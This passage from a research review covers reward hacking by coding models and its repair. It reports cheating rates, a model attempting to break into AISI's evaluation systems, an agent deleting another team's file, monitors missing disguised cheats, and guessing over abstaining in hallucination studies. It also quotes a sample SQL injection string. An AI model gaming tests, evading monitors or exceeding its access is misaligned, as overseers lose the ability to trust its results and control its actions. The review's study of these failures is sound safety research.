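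Some of the cheating is less serious than the word suggests, because looking up a published solution counted as cheating even though the neutral prompt didn't forbid searching the web. The audit is better evidence that the benchmark overstated the models' skill than that the models broke rules.

### Cheating rates in 2026

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. Every model tested sometimes tried to break them. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used may miss cases. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described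 it as wrong less than half the time.

AISI accidentally misconfigured one task, which made it impossible. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but it shows that an impossible task can lead a model to do much worse than special-case the tests.

More recent models range from almost no cheating to cheating in most runs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate in the test. The margins of error are too wide to rank the best models (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an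 interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is clearly real.

Like other comparisons of released models, these can't show what caused the cheating, and neither organisation reports rates from before reinforcement learning. A model may have a low rate because its developer trained it on better tests, or because later training suppressed cheating that it had learned from weak tests. AISI found no clear relation between cheating and capability and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the reward is responsible. Many of the tasks also have little to do with passing tests. For example, in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space deleted a file that another team was using.

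The same models can also cheat much more often in some settings than in others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models working in teams with a shared record of submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so developers running agents in teams should remove rejected cheats from the record, not just label them.

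To test the cause directly, researchers could train two models that differ only in the strength of their training tests, then grade both on a third set of tests.

### Repairing tests and environments

Calculating the reward from hidden tests removes most of the benefit of special-casing, because the model can't hard-code answers for test values it doesn't know. Bugs that the hidden tests miss still go unpenalized. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from models while they worked, cheating fell to nearly zero, but performance on the original tasks fell too. Models seem to also use visible tests legitimately, for example to learn the required output format. One compromise for training is to show some tests and base the reward on others.

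Hidden tests also have to stay out of the training data. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of growing contamination, and Kadam reports that the best system had reached 97% on it by September.

Writing enough tests by hand is slow, so some developers generate them with a model. The tests must be hard enough to separate good programs from bad ones. *ATGen* (2025) reports that the coding model's reward for passing tests soon stopped improving when an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, and went higher when the tests came from a generator trained to write them. The two rewards come from different tests, so the higher one doesn't prove that the programs were better. A fair comparison would grade both coding models on a third set. Generated tests can also have wrong expected outputs, and only programs that produce those wrong outputs would be rewarded.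 Trainers can find these tests by running each suite against a known correct solution, and discard the ones it fails.

Showing the model more tests is less reliable. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents on long projects visible tests that covered more combinations of features, and kept the hidden tests fixed. The gap between visible and hidden test scores shrank on some projects and barely changed on others. On a C compiler, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy many conflicting demands at once. More visible tests seem to help when a model can do the work but doesn't know what is wanted.

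Making the test files read-only stops a model from editing them while still letting it use them, but it doesn't stop special-casing. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, read-only access worked best for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Restoring the original test files before grading has a similar effect and takes almost no effort.

### Penalising detected cheating

If cheating always passes the tests, a detector catches a share d of the cheats, and a caught cheat scores −k, the expected reward for cheating is

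(1 − d) − d · k

In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but at most 65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches 65% of cheating (d = 0.65) and a caught model only loses the reward (k = 0), cheating earns 0.35 on average. That is more than an honest attempt earns on any problem the model solves less than 35% of the time. With an added penalty of 1 when the model is caught (k = 1), cheating earns −0.30 on average.

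A larger penalty for detected cheats doesn't remove the reward for undetected ones, so training may shift the model toward those. Zhong and colleagues' monitor, for example, missed a cheat in which Opus 4.1 appealed to compatibility with older versions. A detector can also penalize good code by mistaking a legitimate special case for a cheat, such as the one for February in a function that returns the number of days in a month.

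*hacktrace* provides some evidence that such penalties can work. Its ten runs described above had a coefficient, λ, set to zero, which presumably switched off a penalty from the paper's cheating detector. Of ten more runs with λ = 10, only two ended in hacking. Eight passed all the tests on at least 23% of problems, while the best run at λ = 0 did so on 1.7%. But one run still collapsed, and another passed the visible tests on 92% of problems and all the tests on 7%.

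As with a language reward, a trainer should check the result with a different measure from the one used in the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can record when a model uses one. ImpossibleBench can serve the same purpose.

### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also measured how the wording of the request and the rules of the task affect cheating. All results below are for tasks with contradictory tests.

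| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| One submission, not several | average of all models | SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |
| Option to stop and flag the task | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
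| Option to stop and flag the task | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The fall from 92% to 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the loosest prompt told the model both to follow the written task and to pass all the tests. A model that passed a contradictory test was still following one of those two instructions. The stricter prompt resolved the conflict without significantly lowering scores on the original problems, so there is little reason to avoid it. But stricter wording made much less difference on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

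Instructions can also shift cheating from one method to another. Under Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system, and four of the 22 models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts. Where a trainer can remove a model's access to something, doing so is safer than asking the model not to use it.

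Letting the model stop worked much better for OpenAI's models. Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a set phrase asking for human help if they found an error in the task, which ended the run at once. The drop in performance on the original tasks was fairly small. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker, so trainers should test this option on their own model.

These results come from finished models. Training is harder because an outcome-only reward gives a report that a task is impossible a score of 0, the same as a failed program. A trainer could mix in tasks with deliberately broken tests and reward the model for reporting them. Reporting a solvable task as impossible must still score 0, or the model could learn to call every hard problem impossible.

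## Code that works but is insecure or hard to maintain

A program can pass every hidden test and still be unsafe. Suppose a hotel's website lets visitors search for rooms by type. The simplest program pastes the visitor's text into a database query, which works for "double" or "suite". But a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` can make the query return every row, and similar inputs can expose or delete other data. This attack is called SQL injection. A parameterized query prevents it by sending the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. Both versions pass tests that use ordinary room types.

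Tests also don't measure maintainability, which is how easily other people can understand, change and extend the code. A program that repeats twenty lines in six places gives the same output as one that puts them in a single function, but to change those lines, the next programmer has to find and edit all six copies.

### Measuring security

Static analysis tools check code for flaws without running it. To find SQL injection, for example, a tool traces whether user input can reach the database without passing through a safeguard. Results vary widely between tools. In research reviewed by Kadam, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged only 9.1% to 17% of the same code. CodeQL also found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in a set of Java code. The rate from a single tool is therefore a poor guide to how secure a model's code is. A large change in that rate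 during training is more informative, provided the tool wasn't used in the reward.

Attacking the running program tests its security more directly. On BaxBench, a set of server-programming tasks, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly. The rest may still be vulnerable to attacks that the benchmark doesn't include.

Security rates can mislead on their own because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. The most useful figure is the share of programs that both work and are secure.

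### Measuring maintainability

A type checker for Python, such as MyPy, finds mistakes like treating text as a number. It can also require programmers to label what kind of data each function takes and returns. These labels help readers, but a correctly labeled function can still be convoluted.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of branch points. High complexity often means the code is hard to follow, though a long, regular list of cases also scores high and is easy to read. The measure also rises with length. Kadam cites a study of 787,562 pairs of functions written by people and by AI, in which complexity measures added little information once the researchers controlled for size.

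Duplication detectors find repeated code, but they can't determine whether two similar passages should stay separate because they will change for different reasons. AI judges can assess things that fixed rules miss, such as whether names make sense. On one benchmark, though, their readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

Two slower methods measure maintainability more directly. One is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code, and the other is to keep changing the code and see how well it holds up.

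### Would maintainers accept it?

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems such as verbose or brittle code. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the average time the original programmers had needed for the whole task.

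That sample was tiny, and METR's reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) used a larger sample and recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bugs described in the previous section. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and weren't told which changes came from models.

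The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their standards differed somewhat from those of the original reviewers. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

Code quality explains only part of that gap. The maintainers rejected some changes for bad style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. It expects that better prompting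 could fix many of the problems.

### Extending the same program repeatedly

Reviewers can only guess how hard a program will be to change later, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program and then extend it several times. One task begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add other programming languages and more complex searches, so an agent that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it. At each step, the agent gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests or the previous conversation. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total.

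Besides correctness, the benchmark measures two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f has a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity and its length:

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f)

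erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

For example, a program might have ten functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Each has a mass of 16, and erosion is zero. If an agent keeps adding features to one of them until it has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, its mass becomes 200. The other nine have a total mass of 144, so erosion is 200/344, or 58%.

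Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test on 14.8% of the steps. In one example of the decline, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison is rough because the agents' programs are far smaller than the human projects, some of which have as many as two million lines, and one long function makes up a much larger share of a small program. Rates of change are even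 harder to compare, since each benchmark step adds a whole feature, while a recorded change to a human project may be tiny.

It is also unclear whether lower erosion makes code easier for an agent to extend. When a prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of steps on which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, although code that was easier to extend should have helped it succeed more often at later steps. Neither of the other two models tested with this prompt improved on that measure. The prompt may have distracted the models, or problems with three to eight steps may be too short for messy code to cause much trouble.

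### Other causes of poor code

METR's studies and SlopCodeBench show that code can pass tests and still be poor. Neither compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether rewarding passed tests is the cause.

AI models wrote insecure code before they were trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning. Kadam describes a study in which Pearce and colleagues gave an early version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot tasks where security mistakes were likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Models learn to code largely from public programs, many of which are insecure or outdated. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated code. It identifies 12 recurring links, but few studies that changed one property of the data and held everything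 else constant.

Across 13 current models, Kadam found that those that solved more programming-contest problems had far fewer maintainability issues per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96) and wrote more secure code. This suggests that training on tests doesn't always damage quality, because the strongest models have probably had the most of it. However, their developers may also have rewarded quality or used better examples, so the finding shows only that correctness and quality can improve together. Security still lagged on SusVibes, a set of tasks in real projects, where each frontier model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests.

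### Training on tests alone

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, varied only the reward while training Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used the PPO algorithm and compared three rewards:

- tests only: the share of tests that the program passes
- quality only: 1 if an automatic detector finds no flaws, and 0 otherwise
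- mixed: the average of the two

They call the method with the mixed reward REAL. It gives −1 to programs that don't run.

Yao and colleagues used three sets of problems. SafeSQL has 85 test problems that require database queries, and the detector looks for SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ has 164 and covers 17 types of security weakness. APPS+ has 519 algorithm problems, and MyPy checks the code's types. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

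| Problems | Reward | Works | Passes the quality check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| SafeSQL | tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| SafeSQL | quality only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| SafeSQL | mixed | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |
| SecCodePLT+ | before training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| SecCodePLT+ | tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| SecCodePLT+ | quality only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
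| SecCodePLT+ | mixed | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |
| APPS+ | before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| APPS+ | tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| APPS+ | quality only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| APPS+ | mixed | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

On SafeSQL, training only to pass tests nearly eliminated secure code. Of 85 programs, the number that were secure fell from 75 to 5, while the number that worked rose from 55 to 74. Among working programs, 50 of 55 were secure before training and 3 of 74 afterwards, so the fall isn't explained by broken programs that looked secure.

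Yao and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that outcome-only reinforcement learning can remove a quality the model already had. They measured the starting model, changed only the reward, and saw security fall at all three model sizes. The share of secure programs fell from 54% to 5% in one of the two smaller models and from 46% to 8% in the other. A run with random rewards would show whether any long training has this effect, but random drift would be unlikely to bring three models to nearly the same result.

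The detector is imperfect and is designed to flag doubtful cases. These limitations matter less for this result than for the mixed reward, because the model trained only on tests could not have learned to satisfy or avoid the detector.

### Why security collapsed on one dataset and typing barely moved

According to the covariance rule, security should fall if insecure programs pass the tests more often than secure ones. The published percentages allow a rough check on the SafeSQL models before training:

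| Model size | Secure programs that worked | Insecure programs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17 of 46 (37%) | 18 of 39 (46%) |
| 3 billion | 23 of 39 (59%) | 28 of 46 (61%) |
| 7 billion | 50 of 75 (67%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

These rates don't predict the collapse. Only the smallest model shows even a modest advantage for insecure programs. At 7 billion parameters, secure programs have the advantage, though that comparison includes only ten insecure programs.

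One possible explanation is that the table combines easy and hard problems, whereas the rule applies to attempts at the same problem. If the models wrote secure code mainly on easy problems, insecure code could have a higher success rate on each problem without this showing in the totals. The advantage could also have appeared during training, for example because pasting text into a query was an easier way to handle complicated search conditions. By the end, 71 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 80 insecure programs worked. A trainer could tell these explanations apart by logging the success rates of secure and insecure rollouts for each problem throughout the run.

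The losses on SecCodePLT+ were smaller. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 64 secure programs out of 164 before training and 57 after, a drop that could easily be noise, but the smallest model's count fell from 59 to 23. Many more of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs worked after training, so the share that were both working and secure rose from 11.0% to 28.7%. A developer who looked only at that share would miss the decline in security.

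On APPS+, the number of programs that passed the type check fell from 82 to 78 out of 519. The number was low to begin with because the model rarely wrote the required type labels. Python normally ignores these labels when it runs a program, so they hardly affect the test results. The model seems never to have learned this skill, rather than to have lost it in training. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised the pass rate only to 23.1%, while the mixed reward raised it to 92.3%.

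### Rewarding quality

Rewarding quality alone can produce code that passes the quality check but doesn't solve the problem. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained only to satisfy the detector learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. In the main comparison, the smallest model passed the type check on 99.8% of APPS+ problems but solved only 4.4% of them. The 7-billion-parameter model's solve rate fell much less, from 59.0% to 56.5%.

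The mixed reward avoided this with little loss in problems solved. Compared with training on tests alone, the 7-billion-parameter model solved one fewer SafeSQL problem, four fewer SecCodePLT+ problems, and the same number on APPS+. Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions also helped, but less. On APPS+ it raised the type-check pass rate to 86.9% but lowered the share of programs that worked to 52.6%.

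However, the detector that supplied the reward also graded the final programs, so a score of 100% on SafeSQL means only that this detector found no flaws. Grading by the detector also favours the model trained on it over one trained with a reward based on security tests. On SecCodePLT+, 82.9% of programs passed the detector when the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on it, against 46.9% when the model was trained on the security tests. Attacks that neither model had trained on would give a fairer comparison.

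Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used a broader measure and had people check the results. Their software combines several analysis tools to look for complexity, unused code, missing documentation, security flaws, slow operations and poor error handling. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical flaw. If W is the sum of the weights, then

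quality = 1 / (1 + W)

A program with no findings gets a quality score of 1, and a single medium finding, with a weight of 2.5, lowers the score to 0.29. Format makes up 20% of the total reward, the share of tests passed 30% and quality 50%. A control run left out the quality term. Both runs used 200 Python problems that an AI model wrote to bring out quality issues.

| Model | Quality, control | Quality, with the term | Tests passed, control | Tests passed, with the term |
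|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The quality score rose for all three models. Robeyns and Aitchison conclude that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's fell by almost nine points. The reward weights may be partly responsible. A program with no quality findings that fails every test receives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.70, while a correct program with one medium finding receives only 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64. A model that solves few problems can therefore gain more reward from tidy code than from correct code.

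In 159 blind comparisons, expert annotators preferred the quality-trained Qwen model's code 78.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't confined to the tools' own scores. But this model also passed more tests, so some of the preference may have been for correct code. The annotators also didn't compare the other two models. The study has no scores from before training, so it can't show whether training on tests lowered quality.

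### Teaching from pairs of programs

Developers can also repair code quality after the main training. In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100 programs for each of 5,000 problems and kept those that passed every test. They checked these programs against 527 rules from three analysis tools. For each type of violation, GPT-4 rewrote only the offending lines, and the researchers kept the new version if it still passed the tests and no longer broke the rule.

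The model then learned to prefer the repaired version of each pair. The two versions share most of their tokens, so if every token is weighted equally, much of the training goes to text unrelated to the flaw. Lu and colleagues therefore gave the changed tokens up to three times the normal weight, with the highest weights where the model still favoured the faulty version. GRPO does not distinguish between tokens in this way.

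On one set of short Python problems, the method raised a Qwen model's quality score by 75.7% without reducing correctness. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took less than three hours, and developers in a user study preferred its code. Lu and colleagues note that their rules cover only what static analysis can detect. A function with a misleading name or a poor design could satisfy all 527 rules.

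### Which gains survive an independent test

Both repairs improved scores from the same kinds of tools used in training. Kadam's re-evaluation tested whether the gains also appear on other measures. It used GRPO to train two versions of Google's Gemma 4, rewarding code for passing tests and having no problems flagged by analysis tools.

The comparison also allowed for a simpler alternative. Without any extra training, a developer can sample four programs, discard those that fail the examples in the prompt, and keep the one with the fewest findings. Kadam applied this selection to both the original and the trained models. The results for the 31-billion-parameter version were:

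| Measure | Original, one sample | Original, best of four | Trained, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Programs with a security issue | 44.8% | 35.6% | 27.7% |
| Works and is secure (CWEval) | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Works and withstands attacks (BaxBench) | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.2% |
| AI judge's quality rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |

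The first two rows count findings from analysis tools, and training clearly improved both. The last three rows use measures that weren't part of the reward, and on these the trained and original models differ only within the margin of error. The smaller Gemma model showed the same pattern, except for a slight gain in the judge's rating. Human ratings, pooled across both models, also showed no clear difference.

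This is a serious warning about scores from the tool used in training, but it doesn't show that the training was useless. Both models had four attempts per problem, and selecting among those attempts had already produced much of the available improvement. A developer who can generate only one sample needs to know how the trained and original models compare on a single attempt. The experiment also had no run that rewarded only passing tests, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the loss of security that Yao and colleagues found.

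Kadam compared 66 published methods for improving code quality on the 31-billion-parameter model. Most did better than a single sample from the original model, but only one beat best-of-n selection on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. With a single attempt, a general instruction to write better code increased the number of maintainability issues per 1,000 lines on all four models in the main experiment. The prompt in *SlopCodeBench*, which named specific habits to avoid, did reduce verbosity and erosion, so the general instruction may have failed partly because it was vague.

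Code length complicates nearly all of these results. Adding harmless lines lowers the number of issues per 1,000 lines without fixing anything. Robeyns and Aitchison's score counts findings per program, so it tends to favor shorter code. Their quality-trained models wrote shorter code on average, which may explain part of the gain. AI judges, by contrast, often prefer longer answers. Kadam found no study of reinforcement learning for code quality that controlled for length. Reporting issues both per program and per 1,000 lines, and comparing working programs of similar length, would help distinguish better code from code that is just longer or shorter.

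Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any aspect of code quality beyond their target, so the rest couldn't detect harm to other qualities. A trainer who adds a security reward should therefore also measure maintainability and speed, since the new reward doesn't constrain them any more than the old one did.

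## Why some reasoning models invent more answers

A model that doesn't know a fact can abstain or make something up. The best-known sign that reasoning models may have become more likely to make things up is in the April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) compared both models with the older o1 on two sets of questions. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand short questions on many subjects. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table come from the card, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

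| Test | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Unanswered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1% | 80% |

If both published rates for o1 on PersonQA are shares of all questions, o1 left 1 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 0.37 of the questions unanswered, and 0.16 / (0.47 + 0.16) = 0.25 of its answers were wrong. That assumption isn't stated in the card, but the rates can't both be shares of attempted answers, because every attempted answer is either right or wrong and the rates would add up to 1.

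If accuracy on PersonQA is a share of all questions, o3 made more errors per answer than o1, whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones. This reading better fits the card's definition of accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly. But the card also describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If accuracy is a share of attempted answers and the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, o1 would have answered just 30% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. o3 would have got 41% of its answers wrong, making it the more reliable model.

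o3 answered more questions than o1, and a larger share of its answers were wrong. If it had answered 92% of the questions at o1's error rate, its hallucination rate would have been about 0.23. So about 7 points of the 17-point increase come from answering more questions, and about 10 from the higher error rate.

The higher error rate could come entirely from o3 guessing where o1 abstained. Suppose o3 gave the same answers as o1 wherever o1 answered. Then, out of 100 questions, o3 also answered 29 that o1 had left alone, and got 12 right and 17 wrong. Those were probably harder questions, so the extra errors don't show that o3 knew less. Comparing the two models on the questions that both attempted, as Tu and colleagues did for other models, would settle this, but the card has no such comparison.

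On SimpleQA the hallucination rate rose only from 0.44 to 0.51, an effect OpenAI calls minor. But o1 already answered 91% of those questions, so its abstention rate had little room to fall.

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but that understanding the cause would take more research. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, found the PersonQA result interesting but doubted that it merited dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating far more than earlier models, and noted that OpenAI had shared no further details of the test. His objection is fair, and the headlines also tended to leave out that o3 got more answers right. However, the drop in unanswered questions from 37% to 8% still needs an explanation.

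### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever c is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing false statements.

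An outcome-only reward has the same structure, and GRPO uses it to update the model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing a fact correctly, and that 8 of its 16 rollouts guess while the other 8 abstain. About one time in three, at least one guess is right. If exactly one is right, it gets an advantage of +3.9 and every other rollout gets −0.26. The advantages add up to about +2.1 for the eight guesses and −2.1 for the eight abstentions, so guessing becomes more likely. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, every rollout scores zero and the question provides no learning signal, so training on such a question can make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

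Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and o1 would score 0.47 − 0.16 = 0.31 on PersonQA while o3 would score 0.59 − 0.33 = 0.26, which reverses their ranking by accuracy. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.7.

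The incentive explains why a model guesses, but not why it lacks the fact. For that, Kalai and colleagues look at pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. They prove that a model that fits its training text well will still produce falsehoods, even if the text contains none. The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They then show that

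error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Birthdays have 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny, and δ should be small after pretraining. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore state many false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

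### Limits of the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for benchmarks, but they ran no training experiment to measure how much this affects guessing. An outcome-only reward changes a model's weights directly, which a benchmark score doesn't, but it is applied mostly to problems in mathematics and code. It can explain o3's answers about people only if a habit of always answering carries over from those problems to questions about people. That seems plausible, since models can refuse less often after training on mathematics alone.

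The incentive also existed before o3. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning too, yet o1 left over a third of PersonQA questions unanswered. More training, a different reward or different problems might explain the difference between the two models, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too simple, because a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. They add that access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when the search fails.

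*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents their account alongside two others. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof applies to o1 as much as to o3, so it can't explain the difference between them. The other attributes hallucination to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Such training could differ between models, but it is a separate cause from rewarding correct answers.

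### Reasoning models against their counterparts

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 released reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. They used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and 17,944 from TriviaQA, an easier trivia set. The changes below are in percentage points of accuracy.

| How developers trained the reasoning model | Models | Change on SimpleQA | Change on TriviaQA |
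|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that using both stages in sequence tends to reduce hallucination and that using either stage alone tends to increase it. Their measure doesn't quite support this because it counts only correct answers, so accuracy can fall either because a model abstains more or because it invents more answers.

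Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that never reached an answer. When asked about a line of dialogue from a television series, DeepMath-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit. An AI judge found that the model repeated a flawed line of thought in 14.7% to 17.8% of its wrong answers. In another 4% to 5%, the final answer didn't match the reasoning before it. For a model trained with both stages, these figures were under 6% and 1%.

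The baselines also differ between models. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same weights with reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning, not of training. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 because testing the base model would have been too expensive. They note that they did no training of their own and call for stricter experiments.

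They ruled out one simple explanation, that models forget facts in proportion to how much training changes their weights. Of the four models whose weights they measured, DeepMath-Zero changed least by far and lost 20 points on TriviaQA. GLM-Z1-32B, which had both stages, changed most and gained on both tests.

Li and Ng (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. After comparing six pairs of models on three other tests, they argue that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. In four of the pairs, however, the reasoning model was trained only to imitate R1's outputs. Their results for R1 also conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, as the accuracy figures below show.

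| Test | Study | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
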